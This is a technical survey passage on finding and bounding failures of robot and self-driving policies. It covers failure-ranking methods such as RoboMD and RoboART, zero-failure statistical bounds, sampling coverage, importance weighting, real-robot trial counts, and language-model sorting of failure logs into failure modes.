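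A bell curve has only one peak, so if red tables and dim lamps both cause failures but lie in opposite directions on the map, the peak may fall between them, near harmless changes. The agent's curve depends on the scene it is looking at, which may reduce the problem. The researchers suggest judging how far to trust a prediction by the distance to the nearest labelled point, and acknowledge that accuracy declines far from known scenes.

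### How often the rankings were right

The tests in the earlier version used pairs of scenes, one where the policy had succeeded and one where it had failed. A ranking was correct if it put the failure first, so random guessing would score 50%. The rows below compare three reinforcement-learning algorithms with three general vision-language models, on a policy trained by behaviour cloning. The vision-language models received short video clips from both runs and a description of the policy.

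| Ranked by | Lifting a cube | Fitting a square nut | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMD with PPO | 82.3% | 84.0% | 76.0% |
| RoboMD with A2C | 74.2% | 79.0% | 72.0% |
| RoboMD with SAC | 51.2% | 54.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o, after five examples | 57.4% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 44.0% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.0% | 36.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 32.0% | 24.6% | 57.4% |

RoboMD did well with PPO, an algorithm that limits how much the agent changes in one update, but with SAC it was hardly better than chance. The choice of algorithm mattered about as much as the choice between RoboMD and a vision-language model. Some of the vision-language models' scores are lower than guessing would produce. Qwen2-VL scored about 25% on the nut task, so reversing all its answers would have given about 75%, unless the researchers counted unusable answers as errors. All three vision-language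 models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

The researchers also tested RoboMD with PPO on five kinds of policy, trained by imitation or from recorded data, across four tasks. Its accuracy ranged from 61.5% to 88%.

On 21 changes that the search had not covered, accuracy was 61% for moving a can, 68% for the nut, 74% for threading and 80% for stacking. The earlier version describes this as similar to the accuracy on familiar changes. Compared with the same type of policy's scores on familiar changes, accuracy was eight points higher for stacking and eight points lower for threading. Differences in both directions suggest that the test sets were small enough for chance to matter. The 61% is more worrying, since the same type of policy had scored 79% on familiar pick-and-place changes.

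The current version's headline claim is that RoboMD finds up to 23% more distinct vulnerabilities than vision-language baselines. This is a best-case figure, and it cannot be converted into the earlier accuracies because it measures something different.

In the physical experiment, an arm with a camera beside it handled four objects. RoboMD ranked bread as the most likely to cause failure, followed by a red cube, a milk carton and a can of Sprite, which matched the order observed on the real arm. Only the bread was new to the search. If the other three were already in the right order, a random guess at the bread's rank would have been correct one time in four.

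### Retraining on the three worst changes

The researchers then fine-tuned a policy on data from the changes that RoboMD ranked highest and compared its accuracy with that of fine-tuning on other sets of failures. Accuracy here appears to mean the share of successful runs.

| Extra training data | Size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 67.9% |
| Three failures chosen by RoboMD | 1.29 GB | 92.8% |
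| Three other failures | 1.29 GB | 75.4% |
| Four | 1.72 GB | 80.0% |
| Five | 2.15 GB | 81.3% |
| Six | 2.58 GB | 64.8% |
| All | 9.00 GB | 85.5% |

The second and third rows are the most useful comparison because they use the same amount of data and differ only in how it was selected. Performance improved by 25 points with RoboMD's selection and by 7.5 with the other. In the TaxiNet study, by contrast, extra images from the weak spot made the generic network worse.

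In the rest of the table, fine-tuning on six failures left the policy worse than before, and fine-tuning on all of them, with seven times as much data, helped less than using RoboMD's three. The policy may have learned to handle each failure less well when trained on all of them, or the results of fine-tuning may vary a lot between runs. Repeating the fine-tuning several times for each row would show which. Sagar and colleagues' conference slides show the same gains but leave out the rows for five and six failures.

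The earlier version also measured the improvement by the distance between the policy's failure distribution and an ideal distribution without failures. This distance fell from 0.0051 to 0.0014. The current version gives the same values with fewer digits.

### Points with no scene behind them

A point halfway between "red cube" and "loaf of bread" doesn't correspond to any object. The same is true of most points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the agent will often propose points that match nothing a developer could put on a table. The reward discourages proposals far from real examples, and the program replaces each proposal with the nearest real example, but neither step creates a scene from the proposed point.

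RoboMD can therefore rank changes that a developer describes, including new ones, but it cannot generate a change and specify how to build it. This weakens one motivation for the method, that developers often do not know what to vary, because they still have to think of a change such as the black table before RoboMD can rank it.

A search can avoid the problem by trying only things that exist in the simulator. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues deform the three-dimensional model of an object, within limits set by the user, until the policy fails catastrophically. Each resulting shape is structurally valid, and the search tests the policy on it in a simulator. This method covers a much narrower range of changes, since deforming an object cannot change the color of the table, for example.

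### A trigger is less than a cause

The list-based form of RoboMD can confirm that a table's colour triggers failures if it applies one change at a time and each result recurs over several runs. Switching off the shadows provided similar confirmation in the TaxiNet tests. The continuous form of RoboMD only predicts the result of testing a change, so its highest-ranked untried changes still need real runs.

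Confirming that a change causes failures does not explain why it does. Red, green and blue tables were among the worst changes for the cube-lifting policy. The policy might locate the cube by its contrast with the table, or the table may fill so much of the picture that any new colour makes the whole image unfamiliar. To test this, a developer could lay a small red mat under the cube on an otherwise ordinary table, then run a second test with everything coloured except that patch. If only the mat causes misses, contrast is the better explanation. The answer would affect the repair, because a policy that depends on contrast may also fail with a grey cube on a grey table, which testing table colours alone would not reveal.

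### Editing the photographs instead

Majumdar and colleagues' method, RoboART, predicts failures on a real arm from edited photographs. It needs no labelled failures or simulator, but it needs access to the policy's internal activity.

1. Take camera images from the start of ordinary runs that the policy did not train on.
2. Ask an image-editing model to make one change, such as adding a person near the table. It produces four versions, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all.
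3. Feed each edited image to the policy and record its internal representation.
4. Measure how far this lies from the nearest representations of ordinary images, and flag the image if the distance exceeds a threshold.
5. Predict a success rate of 1 minus the share of images flagged.

The threshold is set from the policy's normal success rate. If that rate is 65%, the threshold is chosen so that 35 of 100 unedited images exceed it. If 90 of 100 images with a changed table exceed the same threshold, the predicted success rate with that table is 10%.

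Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on real hardware, with two policies and twelve changed conditions. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. If the trials were spread evenly, each real success rate is based on about 20 runs. With that few runs, even perfect predictions would appear to be off by about 0.08 or 0.09, so an error of 0.10 is about as good a result as the experiment could show. An error of 0.19 is small enough to tell a disastrous change from a harmless one, but too large to separate changes with similar effects.

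The group then collected new data in the three conditions where the policy was predicted to do worst, and retrained a policy. Its success rate rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions and two- to fivefold in conditions where they had collected no new data.

RoboMD argues against relying on anomaly detection, because unfamiliar scenes are often harmless and many failures happen in familiar ones. As evidence, it reports tests of two small image networks trained on frames from successes and failures. On the nut task, one of them flagged 60% of the failures but also 66% of the successes. This shows that those two networks were poor detectors, but it provides little evidence about RoboART, which uses the policy's own representation instead of training a separate network on images.

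The general objection does apply to RoboART's threshold. The 35 ordinary images it flags may not come from the 35 runs that fail. The method matches only the overall rate and assumes that greater unfamiliarity will raise the numbers of failures and flags by the same amount. It also checks only the start of a run, so it would miss an oily can that looks dry, whereas RoboMD could at least learn from a labelled run in which the can slipped.

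### Changing the instruction

Many newer policies also take a command in words, which adds another way to fail. RoboMD does not test this, since it gives the sentences describing each change to the search agent and never to the arm.

*Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and Abhangi, 2024) uses language models to red-team robot policies. According to Majumdar and colleagues, it tests how well a policy handles instructions it has not seen before, and all its evaluations are in simulation. For example, a policy that obeys "pick up the red cube" might fail when asked to "grab the crimson block".

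Wording is easy to vary, and the comparison can be very clean because the table, the lamp and the cube stay exactly where they were. Deciding what counts as a failure is harder. If the new instruction describes something impossible, or could reasonably refer to two objects, the arm's mistake may be due to the wording. A tester therefore has to check that both instructions describe the same feasible task, much as RoboART has to check that an edited photograph contains only the requested change. Each of the two searches also misses failures that the other can find. For example, a policy that responds correctly to every paraphrase may still drop the cube when the table is red.

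## How much a sample of trajectories can cover

The four searches described so far all found failures. A developer also has to judge what a search may have missed, and what to conclude from a set of runs with no failures. The calculation is simplest when each run is drawn independently at random from the scenario distribution.

### Runs without a failure

If the office robot fails on a share p of its trips, the probability that n independent, randomly chosen trips all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A robot that fails on one trip in 20 will complete 20 such trips without a failure about 36% of the time, because 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

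To turn a clean record into a bound, the developer looks for the failure rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n independent runs all succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate p is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For 300 runs without a failure, the bound is 0.99%. Any higher failure rate would produce at least one failure in 300 runs more than 95% of the time. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

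*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) recommends reporting the result's two probabilities separately. The 1% is an upper bound on the share of trips that fail. The 95% means that if the developers repeatedly gathered 300 runs and computed a bound each time, at least 95% of the bounds would be correct. It is not the probability that this robot fails on less than 1% of its trips.

A single failure in the 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the developers would need 473 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. If they change the controller instead, they must restart the count, because the earlier runs used the old one.

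The same formula gives the chance that a rare failure turns up at all. Take a failure mode that occurs once in 100,000 runs:

| Independent runs | Bound on the failure rate if all are clean | Chance of seeing the rare mode |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 0.02% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 0.3% |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 3.9% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 95% |

The TaxiNet team's 4,000 runs would therefore have had about a 4% chance of including it.

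A controller may also have many rare failure modes. If it has 100 of them, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, then 4,000 runs will contain about four failures and leave about 96 modes undiscovered. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) examines how many random draws a tester needs before the expected number of undiscovered violations is small. If the probabilities pᵢ are known, the expected number after n draws is Σ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. For the 100 modes above, it takes about 460,000 runs to reduce this number to one.

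### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. They treated each mile as a trial and used the 2013 fatality rate of human drivers in the United States, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as the benchmark. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than the benchmark. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

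That is the most favourable case because it assumes a perfect record. The researchers also asked how far the fleet would have to drive to measure its rate to within 20%, and how far it would have to drive to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists).

| Miles needed | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
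| No failures, rate at most the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, showing this would take 215 billion miles of driving. The human death rate used for comparison also changes during the test. In 1994 it had been 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test-driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries.

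The calculation ignores everything about a car except the miles it has driven. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, argues that nobody would build an autonomous vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence in its safety before it is driven. Its author and colleagues instead ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

What a developer can conclude from the office robot's trips depends heavily on their prior belief. Suppose the robot's failure rate is either 0.1% or 2%, and it completes 100 trips without failure. That result is 6.8 times as likely under the lower rate (0.999¹⁰⁰ ÷ 0.98¹⁰⁰). A developer who was 90% sure of the lower rate should now be 98% sure, while a sceptic who was 10% sure should be only 43% sure. The post acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove this way, and the developer would still have to justify starting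 at 90%.

### Coverage of probability and coverage of space

These bounds don't depend on how many parameters a scenario has. Three hundred runs without a failure give the same 1% upper bound on the failure rate whether a scenario has two parameters or two thousand.

A sample can put a low bound on the failure rate and still cover little of the scenario space. Dividing each of six parameters into ten bins gives 1,000,000 cells. Each run lies in one cell, so 4,000 runs cover at most 0.4% of them. If all 4,000 finish without failure, the developer can claim a failure rate below 0.075%, but at least 99.6% of the cells remain untested.

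How much this matters depends on the scenario distribution. If 100 of the cells account for 90% of the office robot's trips, split roughly evenly among them, 4,000 random runs will almost certainly visit all 100. The runs will have covered most of the probability but hardly any of the space, and the toppled ladder in the dark is in one of the remaining cells. Probability coverage is the right measure for estimating how often the robot will fail, but space coverage matters more to a developer who wants to know every way it can fail, or who expects the robot's surroundings to change.

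Coverage also depends on how many conditions must coincide to cause a failure. TaxiNet's afternoon failures depended on two parameters, the hour and the clouds. With ten bins per parameter and uniform sampling, each combination of two bins gets about 40 of the 4,000 runs, so a pattern there is easy to see. A combination of three gets about four runs and has a 2% chance of getting none, while a combination of four has a 67% chance of getting none. The million cells are therefore a serious problem only for failures that need four or more specific conditions at once.

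### Spreading the runs evenly

Random runs leave gaps in some places and crowd together in others. Halton sampling, which the TaxiNet team used for one of its training sets, avoids this by computing each value from the number of the run. For the first parameter, write the run's number in binary and mirror its digits behind the point. Run 6 is 110 in binary, which becomes 0.011, or 3/8 of the way along the parameter's range. The first seven values are

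1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8, 7/8

and each falls into a gap between earlier ones. The second parameter uses base 3, the third base 5, and so on through the prime numbers, because two parameters with the same base would always have the same value.

Dispersion and discrepancy measure how evenly the samples cover the space. Dispersion is the largest distance from any point in the space to its nearest sample. Discrepancy is the largest difference between the share of samples in a box and the box's share of the space, taken over all boxes that start at one fixed corner of the space. If a quarter of the samples fall in such a box that fills a fifth of the space, the discrepancy is at least 0.05.

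Dispersion gets worse as parameters multiply, however cleverly the developer places the runs. Scale every parameter to run from 0 to 1, and suppose every scenario must have a run within a distance r of it in each parameter. Each run then covers a cube of width 2r, and n cubes can fill the space only if

n · (2r)^d ≥ 1

where d is the number of parameters. With 4,000 runs and six parameters, r is at least 0.125. Some scenario therefore differs from every run by at least an eighth of the range in at least one parameter, which in the taxiing tests would be an hour and a half of daylight or 250 m of runway. With 20 parameters it is a third of the range.

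With n runs, the discrepancy of a random sample shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and that of a Halton sample over d parameters is proven to shrink at least as fast as (ln n)^d / n. Leaving out constants, 4,000 runs give 0.016 for random sampling and 0.002 for Halton sampling with one parameter. With six parameters the Halton figure is about 81, which guarantees nothing, because discrepancy cannot exceed 1. Halton points often do better in practice than this guarantee, but they have a defect in the later parameters. The seventh and eighth parameters use bases 17 and 19, and over the first 16 runs their values rise together, from 1/17 and 1/19 to 16/17 and 16/19, so those runs never combine a high value of one with a low value of the other. Shuffling the digits in each base reduces this problem.

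Halton runs are also not independent, so the zero-failure bound does not apply to them.

### Labelling regions as safe or unsafe

Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, attach a probability to whole regions of the scenario space. For each region, their method works as follows:

1. Draw scenarios at random from the part of the scenario distribution that lies in the region, simulate them and compute the robustness scores.
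2. Use half of the runs to fit a surrogate, a simple model that predicts the score from the parameters.
3. On the other half, measure how far each prediction was from the true score, and sort these errors. With 50 held-out runs and a target of 95%, take the 49th smallest error, d.
4. Subtract d from the surrogate's lowest prediction in the region and add d to its highest.
5. If the resulting interval is entirely above zero, call the region safe. If it is entirely below zero, call it unsafe. Otherwise split the region and repeat, and label a piece unknown if it becomes too small to split.

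If the predictions range from 0.3 to 1.2 and d is 0.2, the interval runs from 0.1 to 1.4 and the region is safe. The third step relies on conformal inference, which uses past prediction errors to build an interval for the next case. A new run is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of errors, so there is at least a 95% probability that its error is at most d. This holds for any scenario distribution and any surrogate, although a poor surrogate has larger errors and therefore produces a wider interval.

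By the formula in the third step, a target of 95% requires at least 19 held-out runs, although Fan and colleagues write that the method can potentially provide its guarantee with any number of samples. They list ten simulations per region for their blood-glucose models, which would leave five held-out runs.

The guarantee is an average over the region, so scenarios that make up 4% of a safe region's probability could fail every time without contradicting it. The researchers point out that a guarantee for each individual scenario would be much stronger and hard to get without further assumptions. A developer who needs only the safe label could instead run 59 random scenarios from a region fixed beforehand. If all pass, the failure rate there is below 5% with 95% confidence. Unlike this test, the surrogate also predicts by how much the runs will pass.

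In one test, an underpowered car had to build up momentum to climb a hill, and the only parameters were its starting position and speed. The method labelled 89% of the space safe and 11% unsafe, using 364 regions with 100 simulations in each. Splitting a region at a point cuts every parameter's range in two, which produces four regions when there are two parameters and 64 when there are six. The number of regions can therefore grow as quickly as the number of cells in a grid as parameters are added.

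### Failure rates from a steered search

The share of runs that fail in a steered search is not the failure rate in use, as in the ACAS X tests. Suppose glare occurs on 1% of the office robot's trips, but the search puts glare in half of its 1,000 runs. The robot fails in 100 of the 500 runs with glare and in 5 of the 500 without. The failure rate across all 1,000 runs is 10.5%.

Importance weights correct for this. If p(x) is the probability of scenario x in use and q(x) is the probability that the search draws it, each run gets the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failing runs' weights, divided by n. Here a run with glare has the weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a run without has 0.99/0.5 = 1.98:

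(100 × 0.02 + 5 × 1.98) / 1,000 = 1.19%

Most of the estimate comes from five runs. The effective sample size, a common check for this, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is about 7 for the 105 failures, so they are about as informative as seven equally weighted failures.

The correction breaks down if the search becomes too narrow. Suppose the search puts glare in 990 of the 1,000 runs. The other ten each have a weight of 99. There is a 90% chance that none of them fails, in which case the estimate is about 0.2%, a sixth of the true rate, and nothing in the results would reveal the error. If one does fail, the estimate jumps to about 10%. If the search never draws a trip without glare, no weight can make up for the missing runs.

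Long runs are harder still, because a run's weight is the product of its weights at every step. If one failing run's weight is 1.2 times another's at each of 50 steps, its total weight is about 9,100 times as large, and the estimate depends almost entirely on that run.

The developer also has to know q. Cross-entropy sampling provides it because each batch is drawn from an explicit distribution. The tree search in adaptive stress testing chooses seeds according to earlier rewards, so it doesn't provide q. The collisions it finds are useful for diagnosis, but a developer cannot weight them to estimate a collision rate.

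### Failure modes that nobody has seen yet

Once the developers have sorted some failures into modes, they can estimate how likely the next failure is to belong to a new one. The method is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Let N be the number of failures and N₁ the number of modes that have occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next failure is of an unseen mode is

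N₁ / N

Suppose the office robot has failed 40 times: 22 times in narrow gaps, 11 times in low sun, 4 times at glass doors, and once each because of a ladder, a wet floor and a loose cable. Three modes have occurred only once, so the estimated chance that the next failure has an unseen mode is 3/40 = 7.5%. If the robot fails on 1% of its trips, it will meet an unseen failure mode about once in 1,300 trips.

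To see why this works, we can set one of the 40 failures aside at random. The probability that its mode is absent from the other 39 is 3/40, because only the ladder, the wet floor and the cable appear exactly once. The probability that a new failure belongs to an unseen mode is almost the same, since the new failure is compared with 40 earlier failures instead of 39.

The estimate doesn't measure how many unseen modes there are or how bad they might be. It also depends on how the developers sort failures into modes. If they split "low sun" into a separate mode for each corridor, more modes will have occurred only once and the estimate will rise. The failures must also be independent draws from the failure distribution. If a steered search returned ten near-copies of every collision, no mode would have exactly one example and the estimate would be zero. Even with independent failures, an estimate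 of zero would be too optimistic, because a sample of 40 failures has a 5% chance of missing a mode that accounts for 7% of all failures.

### Trials on real robots

In simulation, a thousand more runs may cost an afternoon. On a real robot, someone has to put the cup back each time, and researchers often manage only 10 to 60 trials. *Physical AI* calculates that even 20 successes in 20 trials support a success rate of only 83.2% or more. (This comes from a two-sided interval. The one-sided formula used above gives 86%.)

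*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) computes such bounds for a robot arm that pours ice from a red cup into a sink. The arm succeeded in 38 of 50 trials when none of the other objects on the table were red, and in 4 of 50 when one of them was. At 95% confidence, the success rates in these two settings are at least 64.1% and 3.5%. A user who needs a success rate of at least 60% could therefore accept the first setting but not the second.

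Their bound is slightly tighter than the standard one because it adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, so two laboratories with the same 38 successes would report slightly different bounds. The researchers checked the method on five simulated tasks, computing 100 bounds per task, each from 40 runs. Between 90% and 97% of the bounds held. The plain success rate was too optimistic about half the time, as expected of an estimate that is right on average.

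Comparing two policies takes more trials than evaluating one, because both success rates are uncertain. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a test that checks the evidence after every pair of trials and stops when there is enough. It needed 19 to 23 trials per policy to detect that more training had improved a towel-folding arm, whose success rate rose from 56% to 92%. On another task, two open-source policies achieved 68% and 76%, and 100 trials each were not enough to show which was better. The test also could not distinguish 59% from 68% when the researchers varied how often distracting objects lay on the counter. They estimate that detecting gaps this small takes about 500 trials per policy.

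If a developer responds to an undecided result by running more trials and repeating an ordinary test, each repeat is another chance to mistake a lucky streak for an improvement. STEP accounts for this by fixing the maximum number of trials in advance and dividing the permitted 5% risk of a false positive among them.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, allow partial credit, such as the share of subtasks completed. Their test keeps a running number X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials it becomes

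X · (1 + ξ · (r₁ − r₀))

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight that the program chooses before seeing the pair. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can therefore stop when it does and declare an improvement. With ξ fixed at 0.5 and a new policy that scores 1 every time against 0, this takes eight pairs, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 26.

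On five real manipulation tasks, a fixed plan of 50 trials per policy and task required 500 runs. STEP would have needed 376, and the partial-credit test 286. However, the partial-credit test compares the policies on partial credit rather than on how often they complete the task. On the apple-cutting task, it identified a better policy after 29 trials of each, but 50 trials of each were not enough to show that this policy completed the task more often.

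Developers can also save trials by giving both policies the same starting positions, because the comparison then depends only on the pairs where one policy succeeds and the other fails. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, says that detecting a 20-point difference takes 57 pairs. The usual formula gives that number when the policies disagree on about 30% of the pairs, and about 96 when they disagree on half. Trials in simulation can replace some of the real ones, as a later section describes.

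All these numbers hold only if the trials are independent, which is hard to arrange with a single robot. Vincent and colleagues warn against continuing to test until enough trials have succeeded, and against testing while the light changes at sunset. *Physical AI* adds that trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. In the towel-folding test, the 50 trials covered five starting conditions, ten times each, which is enough to compare the policies on those five. If results from the same starting condition had a correlation of 0.3, 50 such trials would give only as much information about success from new starting conditions as about 14 independent ones.

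### The place where the robot will work

Every bound here also assumes that the test runs come from the same distribution as the runs the robot will face in use. Vincent and colleagues state that their bounds hold for the environment in which they collected the trials. Suppose the office robot hits half of the glass doors it approaches, and 1% of the test trips include such a door. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.5%, and it has a 22% chance of completing 300 trips without a failure. Suppose it does, and its developers correctly report a failure rate below 1%. If the robot then moves to a building where 20% of trips include a glass door, it will fail on 10% of trips.

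A developer who knows how much the distribution can change can adjust the bound to account for it. If no scenario is more than k times as common in the new building as in the tests, the failure rate there is at most k times the rate in the tests. With k = 20, a bound of 1% becomes 20%. If the new building contains a scenario that the tests could never produce, such as a staircase when the simulator has only flat floors, no finite k exists and the failure rate can't be bounded this way.

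## Sorting failure logs into failure modes with language models

The trajectories a robot records in service are sampled from the place where it works, so the developers no longer have to guess the scenario distribution. They do have to read the logs, however, and a fleet of office robots may send back thousands of recordings of failed trips. Nobody has time to watch them all or knows in advance what to look for.

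One way to sort failures is to fix a list of types beforehand. *RoboFAC* (2025) describes 8,960 simulated and 480 real recordings of failed robot tasks and divides them into six types. A developer with such a list has to file an unlisted failure under the nearest heading. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025; revised March 2026) instead uses language models to draw up the list from recorded failures.

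### From a recording to a failure mode

Suppose the office robot has driven into a glass door and the log holds its camera images. The recording goes through four steps:

1. Choose frames. The program picks images from around the failure.
2. Explain. A vision-language model looks at the images and writes down what went wrong, perhaps "the robot took a glass door for an open passage and kept going".
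3. Group. A language model reads the explanations of all the recordings and proposes a set of failure modes. Different attempts can produce different sets, so the program makes several and merges them into one.
4. Assign. The program files each explanation under the mode that fits it best, or with the outliers if none fits.

The choice of frames matters because a failure takes up so little of a recording. *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) describes 40-second clips of crashes and near-crashes. On average, only 1.6 seconds pass between the moment an attentive person could see the danger and the event. At 30 frames a second, that is 48 frames out of 1,200. Twelve evenly spaced frames would be 3.3 seconds apart and miss that interval entirely about half the time.

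Grouping explanations rather than images brings together failures that look different. Two collisions with glass doors, one in a bright lobby and one in a dim corridor, produce very different images but may get nearly the same explanation. However, everything after the second step relies on the explanation, so if the model wrongly attributes a collision with a glass door to the lighting, the recording will probably end up in the wrong mode.

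The outliers deserve a look too, since a new failure mode may first appear there as a single odd recording.

### Eight kinds of household failure

The first test used RoboFail, a set of failed runs from simulated and real robots, with experts' explanations and eight expert-defined failure modes. RoboFail was introduced with *REFLECT* (2023), an earlier system that summarises a robot's sensor data in words and asks a language model why the task failed.

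The new method's explanations scored 0.76 for agreement with the experts' explanations in simulation and 0.567 on real robots (1 is full agreement). The real-robot score is more relevant to a deployment log, which contains only real runs.

The researchers then compared the discovered modes with the experts' eight. A language model rated how similar each discovered mode i was to each expert mode j, giving a number S_ij between 0 and 1. Two averages summarise the ratings, where L is the number of discovered modes and N = 8:

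precision = (1/L) Σᵢ maxⱼ S_ij

coverage = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ S_ij

Precision is low if the discovered modes are vague or match nothing on the experts' list, and coverage is low if the program missed some of the experts' modes. If the experts had two modes and the program found one of them and reported nothing else, precision would be 1 and coverage 0.5. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.67.

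| Method | Precision | Coverage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTopic | 0.785 | 0.625 | 0.696 |
| BERTopic with a language model | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| New method, one grouping | 0.818 | 0.900 | 0.849 |
| New method, merged groupings | 0.920 | 1.000 | 0.958 |

BERTopic, a standard program for sorting texts by topic, tended to group the failures by the objects involved. One group had the keywords "bread", "slice" and "toaster", and another had "remote", "laptop" and "television". A language model gave these groups names such as "Robot action errors" and "Flawed robot plans", which would not help a developer decide what to repair.

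Merging made a large difference. The combined score of a single grouping, averaged over four attempts, was lower than that of BERTopic with a language model, but the merged grouping recovered all eight expert modes.

The grader seems lenient, which makes the perfect coverage score less impressive. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal describe the groups produced by BERTopic with a language model as broad and overlapping, and say that they lump together missing steps, wrong actions and actions in the wrong order. Yet the same grader gave those groups a coverage of 0.875. Having people repeat the ratings without knowing which method produced each mode would be a useful check.

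Good names are also of little use if recordings are filed under the wrong ones, so the researchers tested the assignment step separately. It achieved a weighted F1 score of 85.5%, compared with 32.4% for a simpler method that turned each explanation and each mode into a list of numbers and picked the closest match. A mode's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of recordings filed under the mode that belong there) and recall (the share of recordings belonging there that the program found). The weighted score counts each mode in proportion to its size, so a mode with three recordings out of 100 can change it by at most three points. A developer who cares about rare failures would want the score for each mode.

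### Crashes filmed by human drivers

For the second test, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal used Moura and colleagues' dashcam videos from cars with human drivers, because no failure logs from self-driving cars were public. The method produced modes such as rear-end collisions, failures to give way at intersections and unsafe lane changes, and rarer ones such as poor visibility and static obstacles. The list resembled a classification of crashes by the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center. The researchers note that they gave the method no predefined labels. But the language models' training data may well have included text about crash types, so the resemblance is weaker evidence than it would be if the models had no prior knowledge of them.

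The modes mostly describe the traffic situation rather than the driver's mistake. A rear-end collision may happen because a human driver was looking at a phone, or because a learned controller failed to detect the car ahead or detected it and braked too late. These faults need different repairs, and footage of the road alone may not distinguish them. A log from a self-driving car could also record what the car detected and planned, but results on these clips don't show whether the method would use that information well.

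The study also describes all 1,500 videos as collisions or near misses, but according to Moura and colleagues, 750 show normal driving, 400 collisions and 350 near-collisions. If all 1,500 went through the pipeline, the model was asked to explain a failure in 750 clips that contained none.

The way Moura and colleagues selected the clips limits which modes can appear. They kept an event only if it involved a car or truck and the impact was, or would have been, at the front of the camera car. This excludes crashes in which the camera car was hit from behind and crashes with pedestrians or cyclists. For privacy, they also dropped videos near the start or end of a journey, where many parking accidents presumably happen.

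They also excluded stationary objects, so the "static obstacles" mode is puzzling. It may consist of parked cars, or of clips that got past the filter. The explanations may also be wrong. Someone would have to watch the clips to find out.

### Retraining the indoor robot

The third test used a robot that steers by camera through a simulated office building, much like the one Chakraborty and Bansal had examined by hand. The method found failure modes in its collisions such as thin protruding objects, featureless walls and misjudged narrow gaps. Several matched causes that Chakraborty and Bansal had proposed, including glass doors. They had not tested their explanation for the glass door, and the match does not confirm it, because a person and a language model can both produce the same plausible but wrong explanation.

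The researchers then used the modes to decide where to collect more training data. They gathered 40,000 samples in parts of the building with features such as blank walls and thin objects, and retrained the controller. Its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. Retraining with the same number of samples spread evenly over the building lowered the rate only to 34%.

This is the most practical result in the study. Leaving aside variation between retrainings, a 16-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance even with only 100 test runs of each controller. How much the language models contributed is less clear. A developer could instead have collected 40,000 samples wherever the robot had crashed, without naming any failure mode. If that worked as well, the explanations would still help people understand the robot, but developers would not need them for retraining.

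The modes can also help predict failures. In another experiment, a vision-language model monitored a run in progress and raised an alarm if it predicted a failure. The table gives its F1 scores with and without the list of modes in its instructions, and the scores of classifiers trained on labelled failures.

| Monitor | Dashcam, same dataset | Dashcam, other dataset | Robot, same building | Robot, other building |
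|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the list of modes | 71.4% | 77.9% | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| Without the list | 54.1% | 69.6% | 67.4% | 40.5% |
| Trained classifier | 65.3% | 25.2% | 78.8% | 22.4% |

The list improved the score every time, by between 8 and 17 points. The trained classifiers did well only on data like their training data. Still, 71.4% is modest. If half the clips in that test were crashes or near-crashes, as in the full dataset, a monitor that flagged every clip would score 66.7%.

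### Plausible explanations that are wrong

Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal acknowledge that vision-language models may give plausible but incorrect explanations. RoboFail can show only whether a model agrees with experts, who also had to infer the causes.

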